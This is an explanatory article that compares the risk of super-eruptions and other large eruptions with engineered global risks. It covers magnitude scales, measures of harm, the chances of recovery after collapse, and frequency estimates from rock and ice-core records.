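# Ranking Supervolcanoes and Other Rare Natural Disasters Against Engineered Global Risks

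## Supervolcanoes, engineered risks and the question of comparing them

A supervolcano is a volcano that has produced at least one super-eruption, an explosive eruption that throws out 1,000 billion tonnes of material or more. Taupo, in New Zealand, had one about 26,500 years ago, and none has happened in recorded history. Super-eruptions, large asteroid impacts and the worst pandemics are among the few natural disasters that could harm people on every continent at once. People have now added dangers of their own, above all engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons and advanced AI. Governments and research funders cannot prepare equally for everything, so they rank these dangers whenever they set a budget for global catastrophes, even if they never write the ranking down. Researchers disagree about where volcanoes belong in that ranking, partly because they measure different things.

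### How volcanologists measure an eruption

An explosive eruption happens when gas-rich magma (molten rock) breaks out of an underground reservoir and shatters into ash and pumice, together called tephra. Sulfur gas rises with the tephra. If the gas reaches the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, it forms fine sulfate droplets that reflect sunlight and cool the ground. Most ash falls within days, but the droplets stay up for months to years and spread widely, so an eruption in Indonesia can spoil a harvest in Europe.

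The measure of size that matters most for estimating risk is the magnitude, M, which the geologist David Pyle proposed in the 1990s. Rougier, Sparks and colleagues (2018), in *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions*, write it as

M = log₁₀(erupted mass in kilograms) − 7.

The logarithm counts powers of ten. One whole step up the scale therefore means ten times the mass, and a step of 0.3 means about twice the mass. Subtracting 7 only shifts the numbers so that they roughly match an older scale. Three sizes are worth keeping in mind:

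| Eruption | Erupted mass | M | Mass relative to 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyjafjallajökull, Iceland, 2010 | about 500 million tonnes | 4.7 | 1 |
| Tambora, Indonesia, 1815 | about 100 billion tonnes | 7.0 | about 200 |
| The smallest super-eruption | 1,000 billion tonnes | 8.0 | about 2,000 |

The 2010 figure comes from *Ash generation and distribution from the April-May 2010 eruption of Eyjafjallajokull, Iceland* (Gudmundsson, Thordarson and colleagues, 2012), which used ground surveys and remote sensing to estimate the erupted mass at 4.8 × 10¹¹ kilograms, give or take 25%. The logarithm of that mass is 11.7, so M is 4.7. About a fifth of the mass was lava and debris that water carried off, and counting only the airborne ash gives M4.6.

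Tambora is the most recent eruption to reach M7. According to the volcanologist Mike Cassidy in a University of Cambridge press release, an estimated 100,000 people died locally and global temperature fell by about one degree, with crop failures and famine in what people later called the year without a summer. A super-eruption ejects at least ten times as much mass as Tambora did. Toba, also in Indonesia, reached M9.1 roughly 74,000 years ago, ejecting about 125 times as much mass as Tambora.

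Popular accounts more often use the Volcanic Explosivity Index (VEI), which Chris Newhall and Stephen Self devised in 1982. It runs in whole numbers from 0 to 8 and depends mainly on the volume of the deposit, including the air between the grains. A VEI 7 eruption leaves at least 100 cubic kilometres of ash and pumice, and a VEI 8 at least 1,000. Where the volume is uncertain, volcanologists can use other evidence, such as the height of the eruption column. Newhall, Self and Robock concede in *Anticipating future Volcanic Explosivity Index (VEI) 7 eruptions and their chilling impacts* that the index mixes how much came out with how violently it came out. A nearly non-explosive eruption that slowly builds a lava dome can get a misleadingly high VEI, because the dome keeps collapsing into avalanches of hot debris. Comparing eruptions by volume can also mislead when their deposits differ in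 density.

The two scales usually agree, but not always. Newhall and colleagues list the Bronze Age eruption of Santorini in Greece as VEI 7 but only M6.5, and a seventh-century eruption of Dakataua in Papua New Guinea as VEI 6 but M7.4. Rougier and colleagues prefer M because a curve of frequency against size needs a continuous scale, and the VEI supplies only ranks. Newhall and colleagues keep the VEI because the evidence is too thin to assign a sound M to at least eight of the 17 probable VEI 7 eruptions they list from the past 10,000 years. M's decimal point can also suggest more precision than the data support. Rougier and colleagues report that even for well-mapped deposits, the uncertainty in M typically exceeds 0.3 either way, a factor of two in mass.

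The word "supervolcano" spread through a 2005 BBC and Discovery Channel film, and many volcanologists still dislike it. de Silva and Self (2022), in *Capturing the Extreme in Volcanology*, would reserve it for volcanoes that have had at least one explosive eruption of M8 or more from silica-rich magma. They find nine such volcanoes that have erupted at any size within the past 100,000 years. The US Geological Survey's *What is a supervolcano?* requires an eruption of VEI 8 and more than 1,000 cubic kilometres. M8 is a threshold of mass rather than volume, so a borderline eruption can meet only one of the two definitions.

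De Silva and Self also give a physical reason for treating these volcanoes as a class. At an ordinary caldera volcano (a caldera is the wide depression left by a collapse), pressure in the reservoir forces magma out, and the roof falls into the partly emptied space. The reservoirs under supervolcanoes rarely build up that pressure. They grow until the roof can no longer support itself, and its collapse triggers the eruption.

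Most eruptions of supervolcanoes are small. Toba produced minor lava flows for at least 13,000 years after its great eruption. Campi Flegrei, near Naples, is not a supervolcano on present evidence, though newspapers often call it one. The eruption that earned it the name reached only M7.7 or 7.8. But de Silva and Self add that a repeat of that eruption would be more catastrophic than a super-eruption in a remote part of the Andes.

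Magnitude is a loose guide to climate effects as well. Rinjani, on the Indonesian island of Lombok, erupted at M7.2 in 1257 and ejected about 1.6 times as much mass as Tambora, yet Newhall and colleagues put its sulfate signal in polar ice at roughly 2.5 times Tambora's. Most of the eruptions that could matter are smaller than those of supervolcanoes. Mani, Erwin and Johnson (2023), in *Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, conclude that M6 and M7 eruptions can release enough sulfur to cool the climate and that forecasts of extreme volcanic risk should include them.

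### Natural risk, engineered risk and what turns an event into a disaster

A natural risk comes from an event that people do not cause, such as an eruption. An engineered risk comes from something people make. For example, a laboratory might build a pathogen that spreads more easily than its wild relatives, and someone might release it by accident or on purpose.

Official categories do not quite match the division between natural and engineered risks. *Hazard*, an entry in the glossary of the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), sorts hazards into natural, anthropogenic (caused entirely or mainly by human activity) and socionatural, a mixture of the two. It leaves out armed conflict, which other bodies of law cover, so a ranking that takes its categories from disaster agencies omits nuclear war, one of the main engineered risks.

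Whatever the cause of a disaster, the damage depends on the hazard, exposure and vulnerability. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, a United Nations guide, defines the hazard as the dangerous event or process, exposure as the people and things in its way, and vulnerability as whatever makes them easier to harm. In 2010 the ash cloud over Europe was the hazard, and the aircraft and travellers in its path were exposed to it. They were vulnerable because jet engines cannot safely take in ash and millions of people had no other quick way home. The same cloud would have caused little trouble there in 1810, before air travel. Gudmundsson and colleagues estimate that less than 0.02 per cent of the erupted mass reached the European mainland, yet the eruption disrupted flights for 13 days and stranded 10 million passengers.

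Exposure can vary just as widely between eruptions of the same size. Newhall and colleagues looked at volcanoes that might produce the next VEI 7 eruption and found that fewer than 1,000 people live within 100 kilometres of the most remote one. Several in Indonesia and the Philippines each have between 20 and 30 million people within that distance.

### Two positions on natural risk

Several researchers, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, hold that natural risk is small beside engineered risk. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) turned this idea into a calculation in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. A species that has lasted at least 200,000 years is very unlikely to face a high yearly chance of natural extinction, but its survival does not give the same reassurance about dangers its ancestors never met. Toby Ord later wrote *The Precipice* (2020), a book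 on threats to humanity's future. According to the University of Oxford alumni article *We're All Playing Russian Roulette*, he counts asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and stellar explosions as natural risks and thinks the serious risks are of humanity's own making. RNZ's radio interview page *Toby Ord* (2020) reports that he ranks engineered pandemics and advanced AI as potentially greater threats than climate change and nuclear war.

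Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risk, thinks this side has underestimated natural risk. He thinks the survival of small, scattered populations reveals little about how billions of people who depend on power grids and traded food would fare. He also objects to counting only extinction, since a collapse of civilisation could matter nearly as much. Cassidy and Lara Mani, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, approach the question from volcanology. In a 2022 article in *Nature*, they call the belief that the risk of major eruptions is low a "broad misconception". They worry about eruptions of M7 and above, starting one magnitude below a super-eruption, and stress that the world now has eight times the population it had in 1815 and more than forty times the trade.

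These positions conflict less than they seem to, and someone could accept both. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues put an upper limit on the chance of extinction. Cassidy and Mani warn of failed harvests, broken supply chains and losses in the trillions of dollars, which could happen many times without making extinction any more likely.

### Three senses of "comparable"

Much of the confusion comes from the word "comparable". A volcanic catastrophe and an engineered one might be comparable in probability, meaning they are about equally likely over the same period, or in harm, meaning they would do about as much damage if they happened. They might also deserve comparable planning effort, which depends on their probability and harm but also on what money and attention could change.

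In the press release, Mani compares a giant eruption with the impact of an asteroid one kilometre wide, and the result depends on the measure used. The two would have similar effects on the climate, so they would do roughly equal harm, but the eruption is hundreds of times more likely. Even so, hundreds of millions of dollars a year go to asteroid threats, while volcanoes have no comparable global funding.

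Mani concludes that volcanoes deserve far more funding, and she may well be right, but the conclusion does not follow from probability and harm alone. Astronomers can spot a large asteroid long before it arrives. By 2010 they had already found more than 90 per cent of the near-Earth objects over a kilometre wide, as Mani and colleagues note in their chapter, so the spending has reduced uncertainty. Nobody can yet stop an eruption, and spending on volcanoes would have to work through warning and preparation. Both have such basic gaps that early spending might achieve a lot. Only 27 per cent of eruptions since 1950 had a seismometer nearby, according to the University of Cambridge release. Whether a dollar buys more safety from volcanoes than from asteroids still has to be established.

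Engineered pathogens are harder to assess than asteroids because there is no long record of past cases to count. A ranking that covers both natural and engineered dangers has to begin with the choice of harm, since a planner who fears mass death will worry about smaller and much more frequent eruptions than one who fears extinction. The next step is to estimate how often eruptions of the relevant size happen, which geologists must infer from a patchy record. The planner then needs to know how far an eruption would cool the climate, how much of the harvest would fail, and how dependence on supply chains would reduce or worsen the damage. Humanity's long survival provides a check on the result, though a much stronger one for extinction than for milder harms. Engineered catastrophes need separate probability estimates, which rest heavily on expert judgement. With both sets of figures on one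 scale, a planner can see how governments' official risk assessments treat rare eruptions, and then decide how much effort each danger should get, given what the effort would achieve.

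## Choosing which harm to rank: deaths, collapse or extinction

Before planners can rank dangers, they have to decide which kind of harm they most want to avoid, and that choice can reverse the ranking. Suppose one danger has a 1 per cent chance each century of killing half of humanity, about four billion people, and no chance of killing everyone. Another has a 0.1 per cent chance each century of killing everyone. The first is five times worse by expected deaths (the death toll multiplied by its probability), with 40 million a century against 8 million, but the second ranks higher by chance of extinction. Better evidence about either danger would not settle which measure to use.

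In the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord points out that a natural pathogen kills its host only so far as that helps it spread, while someone who builds a pathogen may be trying to kill everybody. Volcanic eruptions also have no intent behind them, so ranking risks by extinction alone tends to move volcanoes down the list, while ranking by large death tolls tends to move them back up.

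### Four measures and who uses them

Expected deaths is the most familiar measure, and health and disaster agencies routinely use versions of it. *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks* (Beckstead, 2015), written for the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, contrasts minimising expected deaths with protecting humanity's long-term potential as goals for such work. It adopts the second goal for the sake of argument, as does much of the writing on existential risk.

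Another option is to rank by the chance that an event kills at least a tenth of humanity, some 800 million people, within a few years. Forecasting tournaments tend to use thresholds of this kind because judges can check a death toll. Such an event can be called a "global catastrophe", but writers set very different thresholds for that term. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, in a 2008 book, put it at roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, as Baum (2009) notes in a review. By Beckstead's figures, the 1918 influenza killed 3 to 5 per cent of humanity and the Second World War 2 to 4 per cent, so both pass the 10-million threshold but not the one-tenth threshold. Of the disasters he lists, only the Black Death, at 17 to 45 per cent, passes both. The $10 trillion threshold can also include an eruption that kills few people but closes a major trade route.

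Seth Baum ranks by collapse. In *The Challenge of Analyzing Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2019), he says he tends to define global catastrophe as the collapse of modern global civilisation, meaning that most people lose the institutions, trade and industry they depend on, while some people survive. A disaster can threaten collapse without causing many direct deaths. A violent solar storm, for example, could wreck power grids while directly injuring almost nobody. Collapse is also harder to measure than deaths, since two careful observers might disagree about whether it had happened.

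Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried to bound the risk of extinction. Bostrom and Ord use the wider idea of existential catastrophe, which Ord describes in the University of Oxford article as everyone dying or civilisation collapsing beyond recovery. *Extinction of the human species*, a review from Cambridge, narrows the idea again by considering only existential risks that involve extinction, and it uses "existential risk" and "extinction risk" interchangeably. This causes no problem within the review, but readers can easily miss the change in meaning when they compare figures from different works.

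### Baum's weight and the time horizon

Someone who cares about both collapse and extinction needs an exchange rate between them. Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, supplies the form of one. For a catastrophe c, the weight w(c) is

w(c) = ΔE[∫ u(c,t) dt] / ΔE[∫ u(Ω,t) dt].

Here u is the total wellbeing in the world at time t, E is the expected value over everything that might follow, Δ is the change the event makes, and Ω is human extinction. Both integrals run from now to the time horizon T. The weight w is the expected loss from the catastrophe divided by the expected loss from extinction. A catastrophe with w = 1 is as bad as extinction, and one with w near 0 is far less bad. In the invented example, the danger that kills half of humanity is ten times as likely as the one that kills everyone, so it ranks higher whenever its w is above 0.1.

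Baum's example is a disaster that kills half of humanity. Over a short horizon, w is about 0.5 because killing half the people causes about half the loss. For a longer horizon, suppose total wellbeing would otherwise have stayed constant, the disaster halves it at once, and the survivors either recover completely after 200 years or never recover.

| Time horizon | w if survivors recover after 200 years | w if they stay at half for ever |
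|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 years | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 1 million years | 0.0001 | 0.5 |

As we look further ahead, w falls only if civilisation recovers, because the same two bad centuries then become a smaller share of the future. Otherwise w stays the same or rises. Baum's long-run picture includes the possibility of humanity expanding into space and lasting far longer than the Earth stays habitable. If survivors permanently lose that prospect, they lose nearly as much as they would through extinction, and w is close to 1. A planner who gives them a 90 per cent chance of full recovery and a 10 per cent chance of permanent stagnation would put w at about 0.1, the value at which the two invented dangers tie.

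Discounting, which counts future benefits for less than present ones, implicitly shortens the time horizon. At 3 per cent a year, which is within the range governments use for public projects, the disaster with recovery after 200 years has a w of 0.499 even if T is infinite. A finance ministry that uses this rate has in effect chosen a w of about 0.5 for that disaster.

Baum leaves the long-run value open and thinks it may be wrong to assume either 0 or 1. He mentions one attempt to measure something similar, a survey by David Denkenberger and colleagues of people attending a conference talk. He advises scepticism about it because the question is so complex and they say little about who answered. A high w raises the rank of every danger that is much more likely to cause collapse than extinction, including nuclear war, so it does not favour natural risks as such.

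### Would survivors rebuild?

Bostrom, in a 2013 paper on existential risk, and Ord, in *The Precipice*, both think humanity would very likely recover fully from most collapses. Bostrom doubts that it would keep collapsing and recovering indefinitely, and expects it eventually either to die out or to reach a stage at which catastrophes could do it little harm. Ord's case is partly geographical. *Why I'm less optimistic than Toby Ord about New Zealand*, an online reply to the book, quotes his passage on nuclear winter, the cooling that follows when smoke from a nuclear war blocks sunlight. Ord finds it hard to see why New Zealand and south-east Australia would not come through, since they are unlikely to be targeted and their coasts would spare them the worst of the cold. The example fits volcanoes less well, because New Zealand might be as well placed as Ord says after an eruption elsewhere,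 but it has a supervolcano of its own, Taupo.

Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, assess the survivors' prospects in stages and reach a less hopeful conclusion. They are fairly confident about farming, though, and put only a small probability on survivors losing agriculture and never regaining it. Damaged topsoil, depleted phosphate deposits and a changed climate would make farming harder, but survivors would remember that it works, libraries would hold instructions, and crops improved over thousands of years would still be available, at least for a while.

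The team worries more about whether survivors could rebuild industry. Industrialisation began in Britain and spread from there, while China, India, Greece and Rome had great learning and wide trade but did not industrialise independently. If Britain's success needed a long list of conditions, such as expensive labour alongside cheap energy, survivors might not meet them all again. People have also burned the most accessible fossil fuels and mined the most accessible ores. But rivers and wind would still supply power, ruined cities and landfills would contain a good deal of ready-made metal, and survivors could see from the ruins that an industrial society was possible. The team judges that industry, once lost, is about as likely to return as not.

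Many societies developed farming independently, but industry arose only once. In a talk that *Civilization Re-Emerging After a Catastrophic Collapse* discusses, the philosopher Karim Jebari concluded from this that there is good reason to expect farming to return after a collapse and much less to expect industry to. A footnote by Baum and colleagues weakens that argument considerably. If industry spreads fast, the first society to develop it leaves no time for a second to do so independently, so we would see a single origin even if industry were close to inevitable.

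Historians also disagree, as Beckstead found when he asked several of them. David Christian thought that some very general features of industrialisation, such as the use of fossil fuels, were bound to appear once a species could pass knowledge down the generations, though he warned that many of his colleagues distrust claims of inevitability. Joel Mokyr thought that no country would ever have developed antibiotics or computers without the unusual scientific culture of early modern Europe.

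No advanced global civilisation has ever collapsed, so nobody can test these views directly. Europe recovered from the Black Death before the rapid progress of the last few centuries, so its recovery shows little about whether such progress would resume after a comparable disaster. Beckstead compares humanity to a sapling tended by someone who has hardly any experience of saplings and could not be sure that cutting off 40 per cent of the branches would leave the eventual tree unaffected.

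Beckstead guesses that recovery is significantly more likely than not. His estimate is for an event that kills hundreds of millions of people, so it isn't directly comparable with the even odds given by Baum and colleagues, which apply only after industry has gone. Losing half of humanity would leave about as many people as were alive in the mid-1970s. Whether they still had industry would depend on who had died and on the state of the fields and factories.

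Beckstead's argument holds even if survivors would probably recover. If lesser catastrophes are 20 times as likely as extinction, a 5 per cent chance of never recovering makes them an equal threat to the long-run future. Science might stall for long enough that a second disaster strikes the survivors, for instance, or an authoritarian regime might take power while society is weak and never lose it. He concludes that extinction and lesser catastrophes endanger the long-run future to a roughly similar degree for almost every risk, with the possible exception of advanced AI. He quotes Luke Muehlhauser's argument that a machine superintelligence could seek out the survivors.

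### Which measure suits which planner

Expected deaths is a sensible starting point for a government, which answers mainly to people alive now. But a one-in-a-million yearly chance of losing all eight billion people averages 8,000 deaths a year, the same as a steady toll of that size, and a health service can cope only with the steady toll. It therefore makes sense to report the chance of passing a death threshold alongside the average. Collapse is also worth reporting separately, because a state that has lost its grid and food imports can do little about anything else.

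Insurers sell most policies for a year at a time, so they look at the probability that a year's claims will exceed what they can pay. European Union rules require them to hold enough capital for all but the worst year in 200. A super-eruption, which Ord puts at one in 200 per century, is about a hundred times rarer than that. Smaller eruptions in expensive places matter more to insurers. They leave out extinction because it would produce no claims.

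For someone concerned with the very long run, existential catastrophe is the natural measure, because it includes collapse without recovery as well as extinction. But the resulting ranking depends on judgements about recovery that nobody can check. Baum and colleagues point out that a person who counts all welfare equally, whenever it occurs, might still concentrate on near-term welfare if they thought that today's decisions had no predictable effect on the distant future. Other ethical views discount later generations or count only people who already exist, and on those views w stays near its short-run value.

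### Mixing two measures

The usual error is to combine the probability of one kind of harm with the severity of another. This is easy to do with supervolcanoes. In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Arden Koehler says she was surprised by how high the risk was, at something like one in 200 this century. Ord explains that this is the chance of a super-eruption, and that his figure for an existential catastrophe from one is about one in 10,000. Reporting a one in 200 chance of a supervolcano ending civilisation therefore overstates Ord's estimate fifty-fold. The opposite error is to treat the one in 10,000 figure as covering every volcanic disaster worth worrying about, when it excludes a famine that kills a billion people but from which the world recovers.

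Ord's estimate for all dangers together, about one in six this century, can be misread in the same way. The figure is for existential catastrophe, which some people could survive, but at least one online commentator has quoted it as the risk of human extinction. Multiplying it by eight billion would not give the expected number of deaths.

Writing each figure in full, as the chance that a given event causes a given harm within a given period, can catch probabilities paired with the wrong harm. "A one in 200 chance of a super-eruption this century" does not specify a harm, so it cannot be paired with a death toll until someone estimates how often a super-eruption would kill that many people. Ord's two figures imply that about one super-eruption in 50 would cause an existential catastrophe. Stating the period also helps, because reading a per-century figure as a per-year figure makes the risk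 a hundred times too high. Comparing the probabilities of different harms can reveal other errors. Extinction passes the threshold for a global catastrophe, the death of a tenth of humanity, so if it happens quickly, it cannot be more likely than a global catastrophe over the same period. A table that shows otherwise combines sources that disagree or define their terms differently. This check does not work for existential catastrophe, which need not kill anyone.

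Baum observed in 2022 that nobody had studied how much material an eruption would have to throw out to cause civilisation to collapse, or how likely an eruption of that size is.

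## Estimating how often large eruptions happen

Baum's two gaps are separate problems. Nobody knows how big an eruption would have to be to bring down civilisation, but geologists can estimate how often eruptions of each size happen, so a planner can consider several possible sizes. The evidence comes from rock and ice. Ash and pumice on land or the sea floor show how much material an eruption threw out, if someone has found the deposit. Sulfate in polar ice shows how much sulfur spread across the globe, but usually not which volcano it came from. For an eruption on the scale of Tambora, the rock record gives a chance of about 8 per cent this century, while the ice record gives 15 to 20 per cent or more.

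### Counting eruptions in rock

Rougier and colleagues started with the 1,379 eruptions dated to the past 100,000 years in LaMEVE, an international database of explosive eruptions of M4 and above. Dividing that count by 100,000 years would badly understate the rate because the database is incomplete. Brown, Crosweller and colleagues documented this bias in *Characterisation of the Quaternary eruption record* (2014). Individual entries can also be very inaccurate. The recorded volume for Kikai, in southern Japan, implies M7.2, but its published magnitude is M8.1, or about eight times the mass.

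Rougier's team dealt with rounding first. The magnitudes in the database cluster at whole numbers, which real eruption magnitudes would not do. For 163 eruptions, this is because the database had only a VEI, and VEI 6 had been converted to M6.0, although a VEI 6 eruption can be anything from M6.0 to M6.9. This makes eruptions look smaller than they were, and large ones rarer. The clustering remained when the team left those entries out, so they suspect that volcanologists round to the nearest whole number to avoid claiming too much precision. The team therefore sorted the eruptions into bins centred on whole numbers, such as M6.5 to M7.5, so that an M6.8 recorded as M7 stays in the right bin.

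Under-recording is the bigger problem, because rain washes ash away, later eruptions bury it, and nobody kept written records for most of the period. *Global database of large magnitude explosive eruptions for magnitude-frequency analysis*, which uses data for the past 10,000 years, puts the chance that an eruption before AD 1 appears in the record at 40 per cent for M8 and only 20 per cent for M6.

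Rougier and colleagues plotted a running total of eruptions against time for each bin to find where the record becomes reliable. If eruptions happen at a steady rate and geologists find them all, the total climbs in a straight line. The real totals climb slowly at first and steepen towards the present, because more of the recent eruptions are on record. Working backwards from today, the team judged by eye where each line first bends and discarded everything older. For eruptions below M7.5, this left mostly the past 2,000 years. Larger eruptions are too rare to count over so short a time, so for these the team kept all 100,000 years and allowed for gaps.

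They then assumed that eruptions follow a Poisson process, the standard model for events that happen independently at a constant average rate. If the rate is μ a year, the chance of exactly n eruptions in T years is

e^(−μT) × (μT)ⁿ / n!

The rate that makes the observed count most likely is n/T. The catalogue has four eruptions between M7.5 and M8.5 in 100,000 years, so the raw rate is one every 25,000 years.

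That rate looked too low because, when the team plotted all the bins, the points lay close to a smooth line except around M8, where a count of about 12 would have fitted better than four. They infer that about eight eruptions near M8 from the past 100,000 years remain unidentified, or fewer if some are already in the catalogue with too low a magnitude. Geologists tend to underestimate the largest eruptions because much of the material falls back into the caldera or drifts far away. At Santorini, adding the deposits inside the caldera raised the estimated volume of magma from 60 cubic kilometres to around 80, and the magnitude from 7.1 to 7.3, though Newhall and colleagues list the same eruption at only M6.5. But underestimated magnitudes cannot explain the whole shortfall, because only one eruption in the M7 bin came near its upper edge, the M7.4 eruption of Changbaishan, on the border of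 China and North Korea, in 946.

To get from bins to a continuous curve, the team fitted a generalised Pareto distribution, a flexible formula for how quickly large values become rare. Of all eruptions above M4.5, the share that reach magnitude m is roughly

(1 + ξ(m − 4.5)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets how fast the share falls and ξ sets how the curve bends. The fitted values are σ = 0.49 and ξ = −0.026, and eruptions above M4.5 happen 0.22 times a year, or about once every five years. For M6 the formula gives a share of 4.1 per cent, and multiplying by 0.22 gives 0.009 eruptions a year, or one every 110 years. The full version stops the curve at M9.3, just above the Fish Canyon Tuff in Colorado, an M9.2 eruption about 28 million years ago. Moving that limit made no visible difference below M8.5.

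Estimates are much more sensitive to small details at M8. The central values of σ and ξ give a return period of about 13,000 years. Lowering σ to 0.475 gives about 17,000 years, though that change is tiny compared with σ's 95 per cent interval of 0.38 to 0.59. The team estimates 17,000 years for M8 or more, with a 95 per cent interval of 5,200 to 48,000. They treated the four catalogued eruptions as a minimum and allowed up to two more to move in from the M7 bin. Reading the value directly from the bins gives about 20,000 years, so the result does not depend heavily on the choice of formula. For M7 or more, the estimate is 1,200 years, with an interval of 680 to 2,100.

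### From a return period to a chance per century

A return period of 1,200 years is an average wait, but people easily mistake it for a timetable. Rougier and colleagues prefer exceedance probabilities partly for that reason, and partly because a small chance that the true rate is extremely low can push the average wait up without limit. They therefore calculate the yearly probability and quote its reciprocal as the return period.

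In a Poisson process with return period R, the chance that a century passes without an eruption is exp(−100/R). The chance of at least one is therefore

P = 1 − exp(−100/R)

The formula that converts a return period of R years into the probability of at least one eruption in a century gives 8 per cent for M7 or more, with a range of 4.7 to 13.7 per cent. For M8 or more it gives 0.6 per cent, with a range of 0.2 to 1.9 per cent. Ord's estimate of one in 200 for a super-eruption is close to that central figure. Dividing 100 by R works nearly as well for rare events, giving 8.3 per cent for M7 or more, but it fails for common ones. Eruptions of M5 or more have a return period of 14 years, so dividing gives a probability of about 700 per cent, while the formula gives 99.9 per cent.

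### Why earlier estimates differed

Rougier and colleagues compared their results with those of Pyle (1995), Mason, Pyle and Oppenheimer (2004), Siebert and colleagues (2010), Deligne and colleagues (2010), and Sheldrake and Caricchi (2017). Of these, only the 2004 paper, *The size and frequency of the largest explosive eruptions on Earth*, had estimated a rate for M8 eruptions.

| Return period in years | M5 or more | M6 or more | M7 or more | M8 or more |
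|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyle | 8 | 59 | 420 | – |
| Mason and colleagues | – | – | – | 45,000–714,000 |
| Siebert and colleagues | 10 | 200 | 1,000–2,000 | – |
| Deligne and colleagues | 8 | 35 | 370 | – |
| Sheldrake and Caricchi | 6 | 51 | 420 | – |
| Rougier and colleagues | 14 | 110 | 1,200 | 17,000 |

Rougier's team estimated that large eruptions up to M7 are rarer than most earlier studies had found. They attribute part of the difference to rounding. Sheldrake and Caricchi used the same version of the database but sorted eruptions into bins that begin at whole numbers, such as M5 to M6. An M4.8 eruption rounded to 5 is counted in the M5 to M6 bin. Small eruptions outnumber large ones, so rounding moves more eruptions into each bin than out of it, making every count too high.

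At M8 the difference is reversed. Mason and colleagues listed 47 eruptions that each produced more than 10¹⁵ kilograms of material, 42 of them in the past 36 million years. A plain count gives one every 860,000 years, close to the slow end of their range. Rougier and colleagues give several reasons for thinking this rate is too low. Over tens of millions of years, erosion and burial remove many deposits, and mountain-building folds others into the crust beyond recognition. The rate may also have changed, since the 36 million years include two "flare-ups", bursts of very large eruptions in particular regions. Mason's team also used only eruptions of M8 and above, so they could not use the far better record of smaller ones to make their estimate more stable.

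The longest return period in Mason's range, 714,000 years, also fits poorly with the recent past. At that rate, the chance of two or more super-eruptions in any given 100,000 years is under 1 per cent, yet Toba and Taupo both erupted within the last 75,000 years. The shortest, 45,000 years, fits them easily and falls just inside Rougier's interval.

The much shorter estimate of 17,000 years depends on allowing for eruptions missing from the record. Papale (2018), in *Global time-size distribution of volcanic eruptions on Earth*, cautions that researchers can mistake a long natural pause for a gap in the record, because random events cluster. He deliberately used the catalogue without correcting for missing eruptions. His rates imply one VEI 7 eruption about every 2,800 years and one VEI 8 about every 78,000 years, or 3.6 per cent and 0.1 per cent a century.

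Chance is a weak explanation for the shortfall near M8. If the true average for that bin were 12 eruptions in 100,000 years, a Poisson process would produce four or fewer less than 1 per cent of the time. With a true average of eight, it would do so about 10 per cent of the time. The 40 per cent recording chance for old M8 eruptions is also consistent with missing eruptions, since four recorded eruptions would imply about ten real ones. In Papale's rates, VEI 7 eruptions are about 39 times rarer than VEI 6, whereas each step from VEI 4 upwards usually makes eruptions roughly 7 to 10 times rarer, so some VEI 7 eruptions are probably missing from that list too.

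The assumption that the curve should be smooth is more open to question. De Silva and Self think supervolcanoes erupt through a different mechanism, the collapse of the reservoir roof. If so, the M8 rate need not fall on the same curve as the rates of smaller eruptions. Rougier and colleagues concede that smaller eruptions would then be a poor guide to the largest, but reply that a worldwide curve combines many volcanoes, which blurs the peculiarities of any one type. Papale thinks the same basic processes drive explosive eruptions of all sizes. *Large explosive eruptions may be dominated by pyroclastic flows* (2025) uses a new compilation of 74 eruptions of M4 and above to compare how much material rose in a plume with how much rushed along the ground as hot avalanches. As its title suggests, the very largest eruptions may differ in more than size from those people have observed.

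The M8 estimate is therefore much less reliable than the M7 one. A planner could reasonably use 0.6 per cent a century for super-eruptions, but the true figure could be several times lower.

### Counting sulfur in ice

Snow on Greenland and Antarctica traps volcanic sulfate from the air, and each year's snow buries the last. An ice core therefore holds a continuous record, unlike rock deposits. Lin, Svensson and colleagues used three cores from each place to look for eruptions between 60,000 and 9,000 years ago (*Magnitude, frequency and climate forcing of global volcanism*, 2022).

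The team estimated the normal background of sulfate with a running median and marked as volcanic any peak that rose above it by more than three times the usual scatter. They then corrected for thinning, because the weight of later snow squeezes and stretches old layers. In Greenland, a layer of ice 60,000 years old can be a tenth of its original thickness, so without a correction the sulfate from an old eruption would look far too small. Because the background was noisy in cold periods, the team kept only fairly large peaks, 1,113 in Greenland and 737 in Antarctica.

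A sulfate peak at only one pole may come from a modest eruption nearby, so the team concentrated on 85 eruptions that had left sulfate at both poles. Earlier researchers had matched most of these by counting the annual layers between peaks. Ash in the ice identifies the volcano for only four. For the rest, the team trained a classifier on 21 eruptions with known sites and used the ratio of Greenland to Antarctic sulfate to judge whether the volcano lay north of 40°N. From the sulfate and the latitude band, they estimated how much aerosol reached the stratosphere and how much sunlight it blocked.

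By this measure, 69 eruptions were larger than Tambora, and 25 were larger than any in the past 2,500 years. The period covers 51,000 years, but between 24,500 and 16,500 years ago the team could not match the cores well enough to identify any eruption at both poles. They therefore divided the 69 eruptions by the remaining 43,000 years, which gives 1.6 per thousand years, or one every 625 years. Dividing by the full 51,000 years would give a lower rate of one every 740 years, or a 13 per cent chance per century.

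### Where "one in six" and 19 per cent come from

*Huge volcanic eruptions* (Cassidy and Mani, *Nature*, 2022) draws on this ice-core work. The University of Cambridge release about it gives a "one-in-six chance" of a magnitude 7 eruption in the next hundred years and a return period of 625 years, "twice as often as had been previously thought". The earlier estimate is probably Rougier's 1,200 years, which is about double 625. Dividing 100 by 625 gives 16 per cent, or about one in six, while the Poisson formula gives 14.8 per cent, nearer to one in seven. This difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the count of 69, where chance variation alone allows a range of about 12 to 18 per cent.

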